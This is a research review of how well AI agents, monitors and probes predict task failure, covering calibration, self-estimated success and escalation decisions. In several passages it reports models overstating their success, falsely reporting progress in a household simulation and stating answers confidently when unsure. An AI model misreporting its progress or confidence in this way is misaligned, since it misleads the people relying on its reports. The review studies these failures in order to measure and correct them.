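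The predictor that used no information from the run had by far the best pooled scores. Information from the run helped a little with the Llama models, and helped more as the run went on. Among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task score still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement was not just due to short runs dropping out. With the Qwen model, information from the run didn't help even after 20 turns.

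Monitors built by other groups did no better early on. Automata, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt from its published description, scored 0.507 within task after one turn. EarlyEval, which they applied as released to the Qwen runs, scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step. EarlyEval's pooled score was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything.

They also applied linear probes to the activations of two open models that had attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each, after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The probes worked, since they recovered the length of the run and the code repository almost perfectly. For one model, the data ruled out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

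*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result: probes on the model's activations flagged doomed runs early enough to save computation, and gave a better early signal than behaviour did. The tasks were different, so both results may be right. But a probe that only recognised hopeless tasks would also save computation, so the saving does not show whether the probes could distinguish between runs of the same task.

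Bulut shows that a probe can be much worse at predicting failure when problem difficulty is held constant. In a reconstruction of an earlier study of mathematical reasoning, a probe reading the first four tokens of an answer had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On repeated attempts at the same problem, it scored 0.496, which is about chance. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of that probe's signal came from three problems on which failures were rare, and in two of those the failed answers were much shorter than the successful ones. A probe can therefore sometimes detect failure within a problem, but the high pooled score came from differences between problems.

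Differences between models can mislead in the same way. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) compared seven models that each attempted the same 500 coding issues once. Among runs of the same issue, the model's identity alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors that read the run scored about 0.60. When a weaker model succeeded where a stronger one failed, those predictors did worse than chance (0.42), which suggests they had mostly learned to recognise the weaker models.

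### When a signal is good enough to act on

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested how accurate a monitor would have to be for early stopping to help. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget with simulated monitors of known accuracy. These monitors could abandon a run after five turns, freeing its remaining tokens for other tasks. They compared this with using the budget on the tasks most likely to be solved relative to the tokens they required, without stopping any runs. For one of the two open models, monitoring began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

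Those thresholds apply to abandoning runs to save tokens. Asking a person involves different tradeoffs. A much weaker signal could justify asking before a change to a production database, where a 1% risk of failure was enough in the earlier table.

Waiting longer may also help. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task and did not let it raise alarms during the first 20 steps. Set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it reduced token use by 15% to 20% across four models. In a separate test with a looser setting, restarting the stopped runs from scratch raised one model's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while letting the new runs reuse edits from the old ones raised it to 71.8%. If the monitor had mostly stopped unlucky runs of solvable tasks, restarting from scratch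 should have helped more. However, the looser setting also allowed the monitor to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, and losses among those may have cancelled some of the gains.

Early failures may also become harder to spot as agents improve. Among the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differ in many other ways, so greater ability may not be the cause.

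Accurate warnings can do harm if acting on them spoils runs that would have succeeded. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) had a critic model interrupt an agent that was answering questions. In one set of runs, the interruptions turned 11 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes. One agent immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", to a question about Cantonese slang. After three interruptions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English term the question asked for.

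### Deciding before a run and during it

An agent can seem to have excellent judgement about when to ask for help even if it can't tell which runs of a task will fail. Suppose that, on the Django tasks, an agent asks for help in 90% of runs of the hard task and 10% of runs of the easy one, at random within each. Overall, it asks in 82% of the runs that would fail and only 18% of those that would succeed. But on the easy task, it asks in just 10% of the runs that would fail, the same rate as in those that would succeed.

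To decide whether to start a task, an agent may need only the task's failure probability, because no run exists yet to assess. If the task is hard, a person can take it over from the outset. The same information helps to divide a budget between tasks. In one replay by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues with 2 million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when it chose them by estimated chance of success and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in turn.

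Deciding midway whether to stop or ask requires knowing whether the current run has gone wrong. Shi and Assunção argue that the right response depends on the cause. An agent should stop or ask a person if the issue is hard, switch models if the model is weak, and try again if it just had a bad run. When two older Llama models attempted the same issues repeatedly, 53% of the variation in outcomes came from the difficulty of the issue and 42% from differences between runs. Some of those differences may come from choices the agent has not yet made at turn five, which no early signal could reveal.

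To test decisions made midway, a tester can note when the agent asks, withhold the answer, let the run finish, and compare it with runs of the same task in which the agent did not ask. The agent's own forecasts during a run need the same comparison. A convincing test of either kind of decision should report:

- **Outcomes where the agent asked.** These should come from forced attempts, with an account of how the tester restored the state of the run. Without them, the test should give the range of possible failure rates.
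- **Pooled and within-task AUROC**, with the number of attempts per task and the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. Only tasks with both successes and failures count towards the within-task figure.
- **Simple baselines** that know only the task's difficulty, the model's identity or the number of steps so far.
- **Checkpoints at fixed steps.** A checkpoint "25% of the way through" uses the final length of the run, which nobody knows while it is under way.
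- **The accuracy of the probabilities at each step.** As Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, point out, AUROC measures only ranking. A Brier score at each step would help to fill the gap.
- **Margins of error calculated over tasks**, since ten runs of one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence.
- **The result of acting on the signal**, including successes lost to interruptions, compared with a policy that uses only task difficulty and asks just as many questions.

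## How well agents predict their own success

A tester can ask an agent how likely it is to succeed before it starts a task, while it works and after it finishes. The later estimates should be better, because the agent has more information by then. Kaddour and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that runs tests to check an agent's changes to real software.

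The estimates came from separate agents that ran on the same model as the working agent. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task description and the code but could not run anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. After the work, it saw the finished patch. The estimates are closer to an equally able colleague's assessment than to self-report, because the agent that judged a patch had not written it.

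The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
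| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |

The average estimate was too high in every case except for Claude Opus 4.5 at 75% of the way through the work. After the work, the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate by 38 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 55 for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 for Claude. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

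The estimates also did little to separate successes from failures. Estimates made before the work had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.49 to 0.78). For estimates made after the work, the AUROCs were 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67), respectively. With 22 to 35 successes per model, the data are consistent with either guessing or a moderately useful signal. Each AUROC also compares estimates across different tasks, so any ranking ability may come from recognising hard tasks.

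Seeing the finished patch did not improve the agents' predictions. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it, although the differences are well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was getting the exact name of an internal setting right without looking it up. The agent that saw the patch found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

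Confidence usually fell as a run went on, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's, but by almost the same amount in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell a little further in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38). An engineer who stepped in whenever Claude's confidence dropped sharply would have interrupted slightly more runs that were going well than runs that were failing.

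Claude's average estimate rose from 17% late in the run to 61% once the patch was finished. Some of that increase may come from the wording of the questions, since only the mid-run prompt mentioned signs of confusion. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs also lowered its estimates.

Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the high estimates. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. All four averages were too high. A second opinion would not have caught the problem either, because before the work all three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

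### Estimates from the working agent

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports experiments in which models estimated their own chances of success. One experiment ran ten model setups, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of software repairs. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, it had to state the probability that it would resolve the issue, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. It was told that the experiment tested its estimates, not its success.

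The agents in all ten setups overestimated their success. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

Ranking improved more often than calibration, mainly among the OpenAI models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning all ranked tasks significantly better after finishing the work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' ranking improved over the first few steps, then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so confidence on the failed tasks gradually caught up. Ranking recovered in several Sonnet models when they were asked to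 reflect on their submitted solutions.

Setups in which the model wrote out a chain of thought before answering gave estimates about as good as those of the other setups or worse, in both overconfidence and ranking, although this reasoning might be expected to expose doubts. These setups were o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with 4,096 tokens to reason in.

The two sets of experiments found opposite trends in Claude's confidence during a run. It rose when Sonnet models rated their own progress and fell when a separate Opus 4.5 agent rated a run from outside. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests the trends may differ because an agent already committed to an action is inclined to justify it. But a separate agent was also highly confident once it saw a finished patch, so using a separate agent is not enough to produce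 doubt. Unfinished work may look worse to a reviewer than finished work. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models could predict their success on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model saw a task, estimated its chance of solving it, and then attempted it in a separate conversation. The researchers warned in the prompt that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". They turned reasoning off so that models couldn't privately solve a task before predicting.

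Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at predicting than weaker ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and ranking seemed to improve, but most still ranked tasks less well than several of the GPT and Llama models. The trend did not hold on longer tasks, where newer Sonnet models still grew more overconfident. All the models stayed overconfident when told about their earlier failures in a further experiment. The most recent models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

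### How tools change confidence

An agent's tools may affect its confidence as well as its results. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident a model was in its wrong answers when it answered from memory, when it was only prompted to use a tool, and when it had been trained to use the tool through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They included only questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions.

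Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On two sets of factual questions, its average confidence in wrong answers was 86% to 88% when it answered from memory, 90% to 91% when it could search, and 95% to 97% after training with search. Running code made it less confident. On three sets of mathematics problems, its average confidence in wrong answers was 97% without a code interpreter, 90% to 92% with one, and 87% to 89% after training.

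Xuan and colleagues propose an explanation based on the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. An agent can mistake pages that share words with the question for evidence, and having searched at all can make its answer seem well checked.

The evidence for this contrast is limited. It comes from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, released in 2024. All the search questions were factual and all the coding questions were mathematical, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. Also, a model that is 87% sure of its wrong answers is still badly overconfident.

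The coding experiments only partly fit the idea. Kaddour and colleagues' estimating agents could read and search the code but not run it, and they were far too confident. Barkan and colleagues' agents could run code after every change, but a program that runs without errors can still do the wrong thing, and the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they ran their code.

### How people compare

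Barkan and colleagues had no human results for comparison, because paying people to attempt long coding tasks would have cost too much. Psychologists have compared people and chatbots on simpler tasks. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave both groups the same questions and asked them to estimate their total scores before and after answering. In one study, they guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions with two options each, so guessing would get about 11 right.

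| Task | Participant | Number right | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches, 2024 | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| 22 trivia questions, early 2025 | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
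| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

In the sketch-recognition task, people's estimates of their own performance were more accurate after the task than before it, while both chatbots' estimates were less accurate. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch out of 20 but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, reported that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task.

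The trivia results do not support such a broad conclusion. People's estimates became less accurate after they answered the questions, and ended up below the score expected from guessing. Both Claude models' estimates became more accurate, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was underconfident both before and after. In a later trivia study from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates again became slightly more accurate after the questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's became slightly less accurate.

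People were also no better than the chatbots at telling which of their answers were right. In the later study, which used questions about an unnamed university that nobody could look up, people had an AUROC of 0.52 and the four chatbots had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.58. Across the three studies, the scores varied more between tasks than between people and machines, so a model's AUROC on one benchmark is a poor guide to its AUROC on another.

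The comparison group was online volunteers who earned a cent for each correct quiz answer, so the comparison does not show how well a software engineer can predict whether a patch will work.

### Longer runs and newer models

Some later results show much better ranking. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models difficult research questions that often took dozens of web searches. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Each model attempted every question eight times and stated its confidence at every step. The AUROC for confidence at the last step averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across combinations of model and question set.

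Halfway through a run, the average was no higher than 0.60, and 90% of the way through it was still below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction, in which the agent drops one line of search and tries another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, and the average run had more than eight. Confidence in an abandoned line of search does little to predict whether an answer reached by a different one will be correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change of direction, and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern also appeared among questions of similar difficulty.

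Agents' confidence predicted success more steadily in terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer. Three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 partway through these tasks and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Commands leave lasting changes, so an agent cannot drop an approach as easily as it can drop a search, and agents changed direction less often. Early confidence may therefore be more useful in work that alters files than in work that only reads them.

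It is less clear why the last step of a research question is so much more informative than a finished patch. One possible reason is that a research agent can check its answer against the clues in the question, whereas a patch can fail a test the agent has never seen.

The agents' confidence estimates were good for ranking runs but poorly calibrated. Halfway through the research runs, average confidence was 77%, but the success rate was 31%. At the end, average confidence was still 65%.

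An agent's prediction of its own success is easier to check when it attempts the same task many times. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran three models 32 times on each of 189 terminal tasks and compared the results with what the models had predicted from the instructions alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points, and two 9-billion-parameter models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. All three lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark but still overestimated their success, by 15, 24 and 41 points respectively.

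Two of those tasks show how much the accuracy of the estimates can vary. On one, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On the other, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

The same experiments offer some evidence that models can recognise success after the fact. Suvarna and colleagues had models read the logs of 32 attempts at a task, score each one and pick the best. On the easier benchmark, a random choice among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts would have been right 42% of the time, and a perfect judge's choice 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's own picks were right 54% of the time, and GLM-5.2's picks from the same attempts 65%. When GLM-5.2 judged its own attempts, it closed 74% of the gap between random and perfect choice.

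Differences in task difficulty cannot explain this result, because every choice was between attempts at the same task. Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, obtained near-chance rankings from finished patches. Unlike a patch, the logs included the output of every command, and the judge's prompt included an instruction to distrust the agent's claims of success. Either of these, or the newer model, could explain some of the difference in results.

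The most recent test, *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), covers eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model controlled a simulated person through 100 household tasks, from waving a hand to chores with several parts. The simulation sometimes interfered, for instance by making an object drop. Before, during and after each task, the model predicted which of the task's requirements would be met in the end and gave a probability that its prediction was exactly right.

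Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but after finishing they still overestimated what they had achieved. Their final reviews were more accurate than their first forecasts, but their confidence also rose, and calibration errors after the work ranged from 9 to 35 points. AUROCs before the work ranged from 0.72 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.87 for GPT-6 Luna.

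Those scores look high compared with the coding results, but they measure how well confidence separates correct forecasts from incorrect ones, which is slightly different from separating successful tasks from failed ones. Because the tasks varied so much, a model may also have scored well just by recognising the easy ones. More expensive models did not always forecast their own success more accurately. GPT-6.1 Terra was more accurate than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 5.5.

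Yang and colleagues could also trace some overconfidence to false reports of progress, because the simulator recorded what each action did. Models often reported progress when nothing had changed. In one case, a piece of bread fell to the floor, and the model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence. Confidence in the final outcome tended to rise after false reports, though by less than after real progress. When a false report came with a revised forecast, the expected share of completed requirements rose by 31 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

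A model can also state an answer confidently when it is unsure of it. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model did this. Opus 5 also made up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, though it was more accurate overall.

### Why lowering the estimates is not enough

Correcting the level of an agent's estimates does not improve how well they rank successes above failures. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to fit the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work to the recorded outcomes. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58.

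In *EmbodiedMonitor*, the same kind of correction reduced calibration error for all eight models. The most extreme result was for Gemini 3.8 Flash's reports of whether its last action had brought progress. Their calibration error fell to 0.03%, but the corrected probabilities were so similar that they all fell into a single bin, and the AUROC within individual runs was 0.50, no better than chance. The corrected signal was close to the constant one in the table of ten attempts.

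A Brier skill score measures how much better a set of probabilities predicts outcomes than giving the average success rate every time, and a score of zero means it does no better. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applied it to confidence derived from token probabilities on short programming tasks. Recalibration greatly improved the Brier scores, but on BigCodeBench the skill scores stayed near zero for every model.

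Stated confidence can also predict success less accurately than a model's average success rate. On the easier set of terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded 72.8% of the time, and its predictions had a Brier score of 0.21. Predicting 72.8% for every task would have scored slightly better, at 0.728 × 0.272 = 0.198. The gap was larger for the two smaller models. The predictions may still have contained some information, but without correcting them, a user would have done better to rely on the model's average success rate.

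Overconfidence and weak ranking affect escalation differently. In the earlier patch example, the agent should ask when its estimated chance of success is below 91.7%. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates from before the work averaged 99%, so an agent using them would hardly ever ask, and nearly four in five of its patches would fail. GPT-5.2-Codex's corrected estimates are realistic but rank patches weakly, so few if any patches would clear the threshold, and the agent would ask about almost all of them. That is the right choice for a model that fails 65% of the time, but it saves the engineer very little work.

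## Whether models act on the confidence they state

The claim that an overconfident agent will hardly ever ask assumes that the agent compares its estimate with a threshold and acts on the result. Three experiments have tested whether models do this, with different results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that each model seems to have its own threshold. Wang and colleagues found that models mostly ignore their stated confidence when mistakes are heavily penalized. Barkan and colleagues found that models act fairly sensibly on their stated confidence, but that this confidence is too high. The disagreement affects how to fix the problem, because better estimates help little if a model ignores them.

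### A different threshold for every model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases from four large datasets. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. In a second turn, each model saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

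Most cases included a hint from a simple statistical model, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. A language model that follows this hint should be right about 91% of the time. The researchers compared cases with stronger and weaker hints to see how escalation changed with accuracy, regardless of the language model's confidence in its own abilities.

All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but they started from very different rates. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. The last column below applies the earlier rule that a threshold of $p$ makes sense if an error is $1/(1-p)$ times as bad as a question.

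| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost of an error, in questions, that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The basic prompt did not specify how much worse an error is than a question, so no threshold up to 92% is a mistake in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, using the same instructions, would go from a system that escalates as if an error were 11 times as bad as a question to one that escalates as if it were twice as bad. Escalation did not rise or fall consistently with model size, since the larger Qwen model escalated more than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model escalated less.

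Thresholds over 100% are extrapolations from lines whose fitted escalation rate is still above 50% when accuracy reaches 100%, so their exact values have no meaning. A straight line is also a rough summary, because several models' escalation rates went up and down as accuracy rose. Each line also combines all the datasets, so a model that often escalates loans and seldom escalates films gets a single threshold that may not fit either dataset.

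The researchers then removed the hints and used escalation rates to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint implies 85% accuracy, its inferred self-estimate is 85%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and group of cases. GPT-5-mini's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out on average. Its largest underestimate was for a group of loans, and its largest overestimate was for a group of comments.

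These self-estimates are much less reliable than the escalation rates, because no model stated its confidence. The method assumes that a model escalates only because it doubts its accuracy, and that removing the hint changes nothing else. If GPT-5-mini escalates loans because lending sounds consequential, its caution will look like low confidence. The method is also unreliable when a model's escalation rate barely changes with accuracy, because a small difference in the rate then produces a large difference in the inferred estimate.

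A side experiment suggests that the subject of a case may affect whether models escalate it. On moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated 68% to 98% of cases with a hint and 71% to 100% without one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as proper recognition of uncertainty, but the results are equally consistent with a habit of leaving questions about killing people to humans.

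### Answering at any penalty

Wang and colleagues asked ten models to state their confidence. Their test, RiskEval, used questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Under the scoring rules in the prompt, a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned none, and a wrong answer lost up to 100.

Their main measure, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which a model chooses the option with the higher expected score, given its stated confidence. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, so the confidence threshold for answering is 10/11, or 90.9%. If a model answers a question and says it is 76% confident, its expected score at that confidence is 0.76 − 0.24 × 10 = −1.64. Abstaining would have scored zero, so the decision is inconsistent. Answering with a stated confidence of 95%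 would have been consistent, and in both cases it doesn't matter whether the answer turns out to be right.

Models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. The table gives results for seven of them on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. The last column is the average distance between stated confidence and the threshold, counting consistent decisions as zero.

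| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Policy consistency | Average distance from threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 0.47 | 12% | 17 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 0.84 | 15% | 6 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 19% | 37 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | 26% | 16 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 40% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 0.82 | 49% | 3 points |
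| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | 62% | 12 points |

The mismatch was largest for GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond. At these penalties, it stated an average confidence of 68%, far below every threshold, and its decisions matched its confidence on 0.5% of questions.

A model can score well on policy consistency by being overconfident. On the school mathematics questions, Llama 4 Maverick was 99% consistent at high penalties, but it stated almost total confidence in everything, so answering was nearly always the consistent choice. The measure can also be too harsh. At a penalty of 100 the threshold is 99.01%, so a model that answers with a stated confidence of 99% counts as inconsistent, although its expected loss is only 0.01 points. GPT-4.1-mini's inconsistent decisions were mostly fairly near the threshold, unlike GPT-5-nano's.

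The scores suggest that the models both ignored their stated confidence and overstated it, in proportions that differed by model. Wang and colleagues divided points by one plus the penalty, so a wrong answer at a high penalty scored nearly −1, while abstaining on every question would have scored zero. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano averaged −0.69 but would have averaged −0.004 if it had acted on its stated confidence, so nearly all its loss came from ignoring that confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged −0.78 and would still have averaged −0.46, so more of its loss came from inflated confidence than from ignoring it.

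Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but failed to act on it, even when a second version of the prompt told them to.

The prompt may have encouraged answering. It asked each model for its "best answer" and then its confidence, so a model that didn't reason first had committed to an answer before stating its confidence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models that could reason first did no better. DeepSeek-V3.2 was consistent on 12% of the hardest questions with thinking and 18% without.

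*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* found a failure similar to that of the models described earlier, which kept consulting an expert at a guaranteed loss. In one condition, a right answer to a GPQA question earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always at least as good as answering, however confident the model was. GPT-4o refused 7% of the questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro 6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%.

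The three models could calculate expected value, but they seem to have rarely done so when answering physics or chemistry questions. When the same payoffs applied to picking one of four boxes, only one of which held a prize, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers read 100 responses of each kind and found expected-value reasoning in 95 of the gambling responses but only 4 of the science responses. In one of the other science responses, a model stated 95% confidence but concluded that a possible loss of 8 points outweighed a possible gain of 1, although its expected score from answering was 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55.

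### Sensible choices from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts, each for a short Python task from BigCodeBench, that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. A model received nine offers in a row, and for each it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had passed.

The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine successes and failures, so half of the contracts at each position were worth accepting. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, and one with perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract.

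All the models stayed overconfident after seeing themselves fail, but their decisions changed by different amounts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and roughly broke even. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its confidence estimates had fallen only slightly and were no better at separating good contracts from bad ones. Sonnet earned more because it had become more selective, which let it profit from the modest ability to rank contracts that it had from the start.

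Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions followed their estimates. They grouped the contract offers by how much money the model had made or lost so far, then found the stated chance of success that best separated accepted offers from declined ones in each group. For every model, these thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. The researchers conclude that the models were approximately rational and that inaccurate estimates caused their poor results.

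The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the researchers fitted the thresholds after the fact, with a separate one for each level of profit. A model that accepts nearly every contract will match a low threshold whether or not it uses its estimates.

They also worked out how much each model seemed to value money, and took it as a sign of rationality that more money was always worth more. This second test could not have failed. It assumes that at the threshold $p_T$ a model is indifferent between accepting and declining, which gives

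$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl(u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr),$$

where $u(w)$ is the value of having made $w$ dollars. If one dollar has positive value, so does the next, for any threshold between 0 and 100%.

In the equation, a threshold of 60% reflects caution, because it implies that each extra dollar is worth only two-thirds as much as the one before. All the models showed this kind of caution, although the prompt told them to maximise profit, which calls for a threshold of 50%. Their thresholds were therefore too high, which partly made up for their estimates also being too high.

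### Why the diagnoses differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Wang and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | predict a recorded decision or outcome | answer an exam question | write a short program |
| Alternative | hand over to a person | abstain | decline the contract |
| Confidence | inferred from behaviour | stated with the answer | stated just before the decision |
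| Cost of an error | not mentioned in the basic prompt | up to 100 points | $1 |
| Best threshold | depends on unstated costs | up to 99% | 50% |
| Feedback | none | none | after each accepted contract |
| Advice in the prompt | none | give your best answer | decline when not confident |
| Reasoning before deciding | one sentence | extended in some models | none |

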